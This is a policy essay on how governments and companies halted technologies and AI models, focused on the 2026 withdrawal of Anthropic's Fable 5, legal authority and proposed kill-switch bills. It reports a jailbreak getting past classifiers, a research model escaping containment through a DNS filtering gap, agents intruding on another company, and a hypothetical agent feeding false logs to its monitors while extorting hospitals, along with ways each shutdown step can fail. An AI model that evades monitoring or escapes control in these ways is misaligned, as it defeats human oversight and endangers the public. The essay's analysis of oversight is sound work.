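The directive was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times.

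Anthropic cut off all users, rather than only those abroad, because it could not identify the foreigners among its users in the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule therefore covered a Canadian using Fable 5 in Chicago.

The government may well have intended to remove Fable 5 for Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it did, and that officials used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. The earlier phone call supports this reading, because officials asked Anthropic to take the models down entirely and, according to published accounts, did not mention nationality.

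The Commerce Department did not officially publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. In the letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. Most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic or from people to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report.

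### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the jailbreak made Mythos's cyber capabilities accessible through the consumer model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

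Officials already distrusted Anthropic. A few weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had revoked that company's access without needing the threat. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted to do.

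Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, said Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions that software defenders normally ask.

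These tests show what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, but officials presumably also worried about what others might get with the same method. Anthropic's answer relies on how it sets its classifiers, which block plainly dangerous requests as well as a wide range of probably harmless ones that the company calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request in that margin past the classifiers, but doesn't unlock the dangerous ones. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

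On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument. Government testers later agreed that its safeguards were very strong, though this too is Anthropic's account. The government may have had secret evidence, but it never published a finding that contradicted the company's. Anthropic also says officials knew about the planned release and did not object.

It is harder to say how much evidence a government should need. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, before it knew the cause, whereas the Fable 5 jailbreak had no known victims. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model, because nobody knows how to make one immune to jailbreaks. An official could reply that a serious cyberattack might do too much damage for the government to wait for a first victim. That reply would be stronger if the withdrawn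 model could do something dangerous that the models left in service could not, which Anthropic disputed.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rule-making. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered foreigners of every nationality.

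That breadth is hard to reconcile with the rules Lutnick cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

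A more basic problem is that Fable 5 never left Anthropic's servers, and its users never saw the weights or source code. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. In 2016 the department explained that potential access is not a release, and it has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could argue that answers reveal more than they seem to, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code an export, it is difficult to see why the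 possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks, so a sufficiently dangerous answer might itself be an export. This would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were unreliable, so the dispute again depends on the jailbreak. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

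The clearest legal case concerns foreign employees who handle the weights themselves. But Rozenshtein observes that these employees may include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded any power Congress had granted. Five days earlier, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties had asked Lutnick for his legal basis, his technical evidence and his criteria for restoring access. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. In late July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still described the legal question as unsettled. The government had stopped a model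 under a disputed power because the developer chose to comply first and negotiate afterwards. Anthropic had strong reasons to do so, including the threat of prosecution and a planned stock market listing. A company that sued immediately might have delayed the halt. Members of Congress have since proposed a dedicated shutdown power.

### The return in stages

Officials gave inconsistent accounts of what would end the halt. Sacks said the government wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Another official had told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, which no change to Fable 5 could achieve. Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what the restart condition was. Its technical staff were in Washington within two days, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

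Mythos 5 came back first, although it had the weaker safeguards. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply it without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use the model again too. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in the month (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Returning Mythos 5 first makes sense if the main worry was who would use the model, because the government could vet a hundred organisations but not the public.

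Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the model slightly less useful. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for people defending software, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

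Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for testing. It began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first. An agreed scale might have settled the June argument faster, though officials would still have had to trust whoever did the scoring.

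Nobody outside the talks could check the conditions for Fable 5's return, whereas the FAA had invited public comment on its conditions for the MAX. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" but did not say what had satisfied him.

### What users lost

Fable 5 had been in service for only three days when it went offline for 18 days, so few people can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and GitHub's customers, for example, could still use Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Both facts fit Hua's finding that the suspension had no clear effect on programmers' output.

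Still, an older model could not replace what some users lost. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Companies using Mythos to search their own software for flaws had to work with weaker tools. Nearly 150 security specialists eventually signed an open letter against the order, arguing that attackers using other models would face no such restriction.

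Legion's losses are harder to assess. The company, which has developers in Canada, told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That seems exaggerated, because the model had existed for three days and Legion's developers could still use Anthropic's older models. Legion's stronger argument was that competitors might get ahead during a suspension and stay ahead.

The order also made other governments reconsider their dependence on American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week before the order, the administration had directed that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which US forces depend, yet the order made Anthropic do much the same to allied governments.

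OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It first gave government-approved partners a preview, then released the model more widely in July. According to Perez, the delay was based on voluntary agreements and OpenAI complied under protest. But nobody tried to withdraw the models that OpenAI, Google and others already had in service. The events of June 2026 therefore provide no evidence about how a government would halt all AI services, or what people would do without any of them.

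### Cruise's driverless cars

In 2023, California halted a fleet of AI-driven taxis run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the company soon imposed a wider halt than the state had required. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

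The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed it ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials, but that a poor connection had sometimes interfered and the employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

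The department could stop driverless cars only in California, but Cruise also operated in other states. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide. It could act quickly because it owned and ran all the cars, as Anthropic ran all copies of Fable 5. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions.

Cruise fixed its software, but it had lost regulators' trust, and in 2024 its cars returned to the road only with human drivers supervising. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, before driverless service had resumed. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept running driverless taxis in San Francisco throughout, because the state had judged Cruise's cars and conduct, not driverless cars in general.

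### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's government was the first to halt a major AI chatbot. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

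The authority then published a list of conditions. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and giving users clearer information about their data and a way to object to its use in training. None of these changes required a new model, which helps explain why the block lasted only four weeks.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. In an early version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of one such tool, Tor.

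In the later version, which covered more than 36,000 users, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These effects partly cancel out, which is consistent with the absence of a clear overall effect. The change in results between versions is a reason not to rely on the dramatic early figure. ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions and wrote short pieces of code that people copied by hand, so the study cannot show what would happen if a company lost agents that write most of its software.

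During the block, people in Italy could still reach ChatGPT by using a virtual private network to appear to be in France. A block in one country can inconvenience most people there, but determined users can still reach a dangerous model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, no one could reach the model from any country.

### Pauses that companies chose

In 2026 AI companies also began to halt some of their own development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August, its first over safety. The company had concluded that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy already committed it to pausing development at that level.

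A second pause came after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company's kill switch had also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

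OpenAI has since built a faster shutdown system. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring software detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

That is far quicker than the hours Anthropic took in June, but the two times measure different things. OpenAI's time is counted from when somebody gives the order, after staff have noticed a problem and decided to act. The system also works only on jobs that OpenAI is running. If a model had already started a program on somebody else's computer, stopping the job would not stop that program. In July, the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they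 were.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. No outside body had to approve the restart, whereas the FAA had to approve the MAX's return to service. Three days before the September pause ended, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called it an aspiration for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

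Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted it to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei said that the delay would last until January and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

The delay probably changes little on its own. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact number deserves little weight. But the effect is probably much smaller than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run waits, and other companies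 can keep training.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised a similar concern in early September. He told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls. OpenAI built some such controls after its September pause. Outsiders have no agreed way to check how much safer Anthropic's delay will make its next training run.

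## Control points and legal authority, then and in AI

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause their own training because they controlled the computers and did not need anyone's permission. Many other halts involved at least two parties, one that controlled the technology in practice and another that had the authority, or at least the wish, to stop it. The table compares the main cases by control point (the place from which people could stop many units at once), who gave the order, the legal basis and how long the halt took.

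| Case | Control point | Who ordered the halt | Legal basis | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | FAA Command Center and 22 regional centres | FAA managers | General duty to run the airspace safely | About 2½ hours from the order to land |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 59 airlines | National aviation regulators | In the US, standing emergency powers | 3 days from the second crash to the US order, 135 from the first |
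| Japan's reactors, 2011–12 | The power companies | Nobody, for the fleet as a whole | Routine inspection rules and a new political condition for restarting | About 14 months |
| Tylenol capsules, 1982 | Shops | Johnson & Johnson | Voluntary; the FDA could not order a recall | National withdrawal on the sixth day |
| Galaxy Note 7, 2016–17 | Sellers, phone networks and software updates | Samsung, with US regulators | Recall agreed with the regulator; hazardous-materials law for the aircraft ban | Over 4 months from the first recall to a 97% return rate in the US |
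| Cruise taxis, 2023 | Cruise's control of its own cars | California, then Cruise itself | State permits | 22 days from the collision in California, 24 elsewhere |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic's servers | US Commerce Department | Export controls, disputed | Under 5 hours from the written order |

The times start from different events, so they are only roughly comparable, but people often took longer to decide on a halt than to carry it out. The FAA let the MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash, but its order then took effect at once. In the airspace closure, the order to land came less than an hour after the first crash that day, and controllers needed much longer to land every plane. Samsung's recall was slow because millions of customers already had the phones.

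### Which conditions were necessary

Every halt in the table depended on people who could reach nearly all of the units. A few dozen airlines flew all the MAXs, and a small number of power companies ran Japan's reactors. Where control was more scattered, some units stayed in use. Private pilots took off from airfields without control towers in 2001, and thousands of Verizon customers kept using their Note 7s.

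Somebody also had to act on incomplete evidence, because a fast halt can't wait for a full explanation. Regulators grounded the MAX before they knew why it had crashed, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew its capsules without knowing who was poisoning them. Japan's government even kept reactors offline while stating that they met the existing safety standards.

Some halts went ahead without a clear legal power because the people in control agreed with them or chose not to fight. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had no such power when he asked Chubu Electric to close Hamaoka, and the FAA manager who grounded flights in 2001 could cite only the general duties of his job. Anthropic was less willing, and complied only with a written order that threatened penalties. Legal authority therefore matters most when the operator disagrees, which is likely when a company thinks its product is safe and expects to lose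 a lot by withdrawing it.

Other conditions helped but were not necessary. A prepared plan might have made the 2001 shutdown smoother, but officials cleared the airspace without using the one they had. Substitutes made long halts bearable, although people accepted a two-day airspace closure with no good replacement for long flights. Having a single decision-maker saved time, but all of Japan's nuclear reactors went offline without one.

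### Halts that did not happen

The table includes only cases where a halt happened, which limits what the comparison can prove. One halt without a clear legal power is enough to show that such a power is not strictly necessary. But a condition shared by every halt may be just as common among dangerous technologies that nobody stopped, so the table can't show that it caused the halts. For example, groundings alone can't show that a regulator with emergency powers and a short list of airlines will stop a dangerous aircraft.

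Control and authority made the MAX grounding possible, but they were not enough to make it happen. From October 2018 to March 2019, while the MAX kept flying, the FAA had the same statute and could instruct the same airlines as on the day of the grounding. From December, it also had a warning from its own engineers of further crashes. It grounded the MAX in March, after a second one crashed, new evidence linked the two accidents, and other regulators acted first.

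For AI, Perez's incident study is a broader check because it includes the roughly 80% of cases in which nobody intervened. Perez took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and set aside 80 to develop the questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified the other 1,400 independently. Perez then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

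The system was stopped in 241 of the cases, or 20%. Institutions made 209 of those stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered stops in 58, courts ordered them in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. Only 32 stops came from automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to the popular idea of a kill switch.

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the remaining 972 incidents. In 340 of them a stop was available and nobody used it, much as the FAA left its emergency power unused after the first MAX crash. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For the most autonomous systems, by contrast, the gap was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 were software agents, and most of the rest were vehicles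 and robots, so the study contains very little evidence about the kind of AI that now worries governments most.

The proportions are rough. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He also chose to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Counting them as technical gaps would make the legal share much smaller.

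The definition of a stop is hard to apply too. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash counts as one, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child does not, because the harm was considered already over. The database also collects things that went wrong, and if staff quietly switch off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, nobody is likely to report it. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI.

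### Who could stop an AI system

How easily someone could stop AI in the United States depends on what they want to stop.

| What to stop | Control point | Who could order it | Legal basis | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own training run | The company's computers | The company | None needed | 35 seconds to stop model output in OpenAI's research jobs |
| One hosted model | The developer's servers | The developer, or possibly the Commerce Department | None needed by the developer; disputed export controls | Hours |
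| A model on another firm's machines | That firm, its data centre or its network providers | Probably a court | No dedicated law | Unknown |
| All AI services | Every provider, or the data centres and power companies | Nobody with clear authority | No dedicated law | Unknown |

A hosted model is in one respect easier to halt than an aircraft type, because one developer controls it, while control of an aircraft type is spread across dozens of airlines. Halting a model is harder when it runs on computers the developer doesn't control, or when nobody knows the source of the problem.

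Feldgoise and colleagues identify an "intervention owner" with technical control at each level of intervention, from chips and buildings up to software and networks. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can block that account. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, organisations may have to coordinate several broader interventions.

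Before ordering any of this, an official would need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to check that it worked. In 2001 the FAA could answer most of these questions within minutes, because it had radar, and the airlines' representatives sat in its Command Center. By contrast, OpenAI took four days to trace the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents, according to Perez.

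### From monitoring to cutting the power

The bluntest intervention is to cut the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, treat it as the last step on a ladder of six. They give a reason why each step might fail:

1. The developer, or the business that deploys the AI, monitors it. The AI may conceal what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
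2. The developer or a cloud provider disconnects the AI from the network or cancels its passwords and access keys. The AI may have other accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on machines that the developer does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order to overcome a refusal would take time.
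5. The authorities force network companies to disconnect the facility. They would have to reach every company with a connection to it, using legal powers that are untested or poorly suited to the task.
6. A utility, a grid operator or the government cuts the facility's grid power. Backup generators may keep it running, or the AI may be using computers outside the United States.

Cutting the power would be most useful in moderately severe emergencies. Companies can handle minor incidents themselves, and in a catastrophe officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, retrains it as an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extorting money from them. It sends the firm false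 logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot help because it has no control over the retrained agent or the machines it runs on.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly in such a case. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even a valid order might not stop the AI at once, because data centres can run on backup power, as they did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building, and there are many candidates because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. If the agent could quickly move to other machines, cutting the power would achieve little.

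The Brown paper suggests that President Donald Trump was too confident when he said of AI systems in September 2026 that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). In the older cases, governments rarely needed physical force, because airlines, power companies and shops did as they were told or asked. The nearest equivalent to cutting the power was sending fighters after private aircraft in 2001, and the Air Force at least knew where those aircraft were.

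American courts have some experience with emergency orders against computer systems. They have authorised investigators to disrupt botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but Perez points out that they first had to identify which machines to target. Agencies can go further and have a model destroyed. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete any models it had developed with face data collected through its app. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, and an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copy survives.

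### What existing law allows

Perez also examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies written specifically for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop anything. They are the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two measures each from China and South Korea. Most provide for suspending a service. Just three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, deal with stopping an AI system in operation.

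Vietnam's law divides the responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require them to suspend or recall it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no dedicated organisation supports it.

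The EU has the clearest power over the models themselves. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also requires "high-risk" AI systems to have a stop button or similar control that halts them in a safe state. This control is for the staff of the organisation using the system, and no public authority has the power to use it.

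No US law written specifically for AI lets officials halt a running system. In June 2026, a week before the Fable 5 directive, Trump signed an executive order that recognised the risks of frontier models but did not specify who could order a halt.

Perez's survey is probably incomplete, and by design it excludes laws not written for AI. Governments used such laws to halt Fable 5 (export controls), Cruise's taxis (vehicle permits) and ChatGPT in Italy (data protection), so they have more power to stop AI than the figure of seven out of 40 suggests. But a law made for another purpose may fit badly, as the export rules did in June 2026.

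### The proposals in December 2026

The most developed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

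These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off particular users or shut the system down entirely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could determine that such an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records and tell users about the order where practicable. The government would check that the company had complied. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

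A covered incident can be any of four things:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

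Incidents during structured testing do not count.

The bill probably would not have covered either of the events that made shutdown powers a political issue in 2026. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but the model was following their instructions and nobody had died or lost money. The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's computers, but the model would still have been unreleased.

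The bill also would not clearly reach the firm in the Brown paper's scenario. A mid-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one AI system. The developer that licensed the model to the firm might be large enough, but it could not stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

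The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

A simpler Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would have required developers to give humans a way to shut their systems down. Kennedy tried to pass it in September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another House bill, addresses how to find the system. It would set national standards for tracking AI agents,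 verifying who built and operates them, and letting people revoke the agents' access, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, separately issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. The Cruise case suggests that a state's action can have effects beyond its borders. But the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stronger protections.

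In September, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Even with a kill switch, Britain could not stop an American model from running in the United States, though it could block access to it from Britain, as Italy did within its own borders with ChatGPT.

### The case for and against a standing authority

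The main argument for giving officials a standing authority to halt AI is that they will try to halt it even without one. In June 2026 they relied on disputed export controls and gave no reasons in their letter. If Anthropic had gone to court at once, a judge might have had to decide, while the supposed danger continued, whether chatting with a model counts as an export. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have to identify an incident, act in proportion to it and explain the decision to Congress. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the legal process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

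A standing authority would also help when a company honestly disagrees about the danger. Boeing defended the MAX until the day the FAA grounded it, and the FAA did not need Boeing's consent. Perez wants an emergency power that also covers the companies that own the infrastructure, because the developer may not be able to stop the system. He would add a duty to maintain a means of stopping the system at each point where it can be stopped, and would give independent evaluators access to the evidence.

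Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that it remains dangerously unclear who would order an AI shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to this objection. Read literally, its definition of a loss-of-control scenario could cover a programming agent that rewrites a test to pass it. Yet the secretary could not act on strong evidence that a disaster was coming unless a covered incident had already happened. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", a different test from the bill's. The FAA grounded the MAX because two crashes might have shared a cause, a threshold that was easier to understand and better suited to prevention.

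Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the whole debate is misplaced. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead. Monitoring has to come first, since nobody can stop an incident they have not noticed, but it does not establish who has the authority to act on the findings.

A more serious worry is that a future secretary might abuse a shutdown order to punish a company or favour its competitors. Officials already distrusted Anthropic before they heard about the jailbreak. The FAA has similar powers over aircraft, but it employs engineers who certify them and has decades of experience with groundings. No American agency has a comparable record with AI. Under the bill, a company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request to the secretary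 would not suspend the order, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail.

Wrongful halts could also happen without bad faith. In 1979, a simulation tape nearly led controllers to ground civil aircraft over part of the United States. Criminals or foreign governments might also attack the shutdown mechanism. Perez cites Triton, malicious software that attackers put into an industrial plant's safety controllers in 2017, causing the controllers to shut the plant down. The damage from a mistaken AI shutdown would grow as more businesses came to rely on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern within days of the bill's introduction. The bill would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but it does not set a date or a condition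 for an order to end.

Courts may not be able to correct a wrongful halt in time. In 2010 a federal judge blocked the government's six-month suspension of deepwater drilling, criticising it for treating every rig as being as dangerous as the one that failed. The Interior Department withdrew the suspension and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013 because the injunction covered only the original order. An AI company that won its case could likewise face a second shutdown order.

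## Costs, pressure to restart and the decision to resume

The people losing money from a halt usually press for a restart, and whoever ordered the halt has to judge whether it is safe to agree. Courts seldom end a halt by cancelling it. Officials faced strong pressure to lift halts twice in 2010, when volcanic ash closed much of Europe's airspace and when the US government suspended deepwater oil drilling.

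### The volcanic ash closure

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began erupting more forcefully on 14 April 2010, and the wind carried its ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world. Ash had damaged jet engines over Indonesia and Alaska in the 1980s, so the International Civil Aviation Organisation, a United Nations body, advised aircraft to avoid ash "regardless of ash concentration", according to *A history of ash and aviation* by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. At midday on 15 April NATS, which runs British air traffic control, stopped handling airline flights in airspace that contained ash. Other European countries did the same as the cloud reached them.

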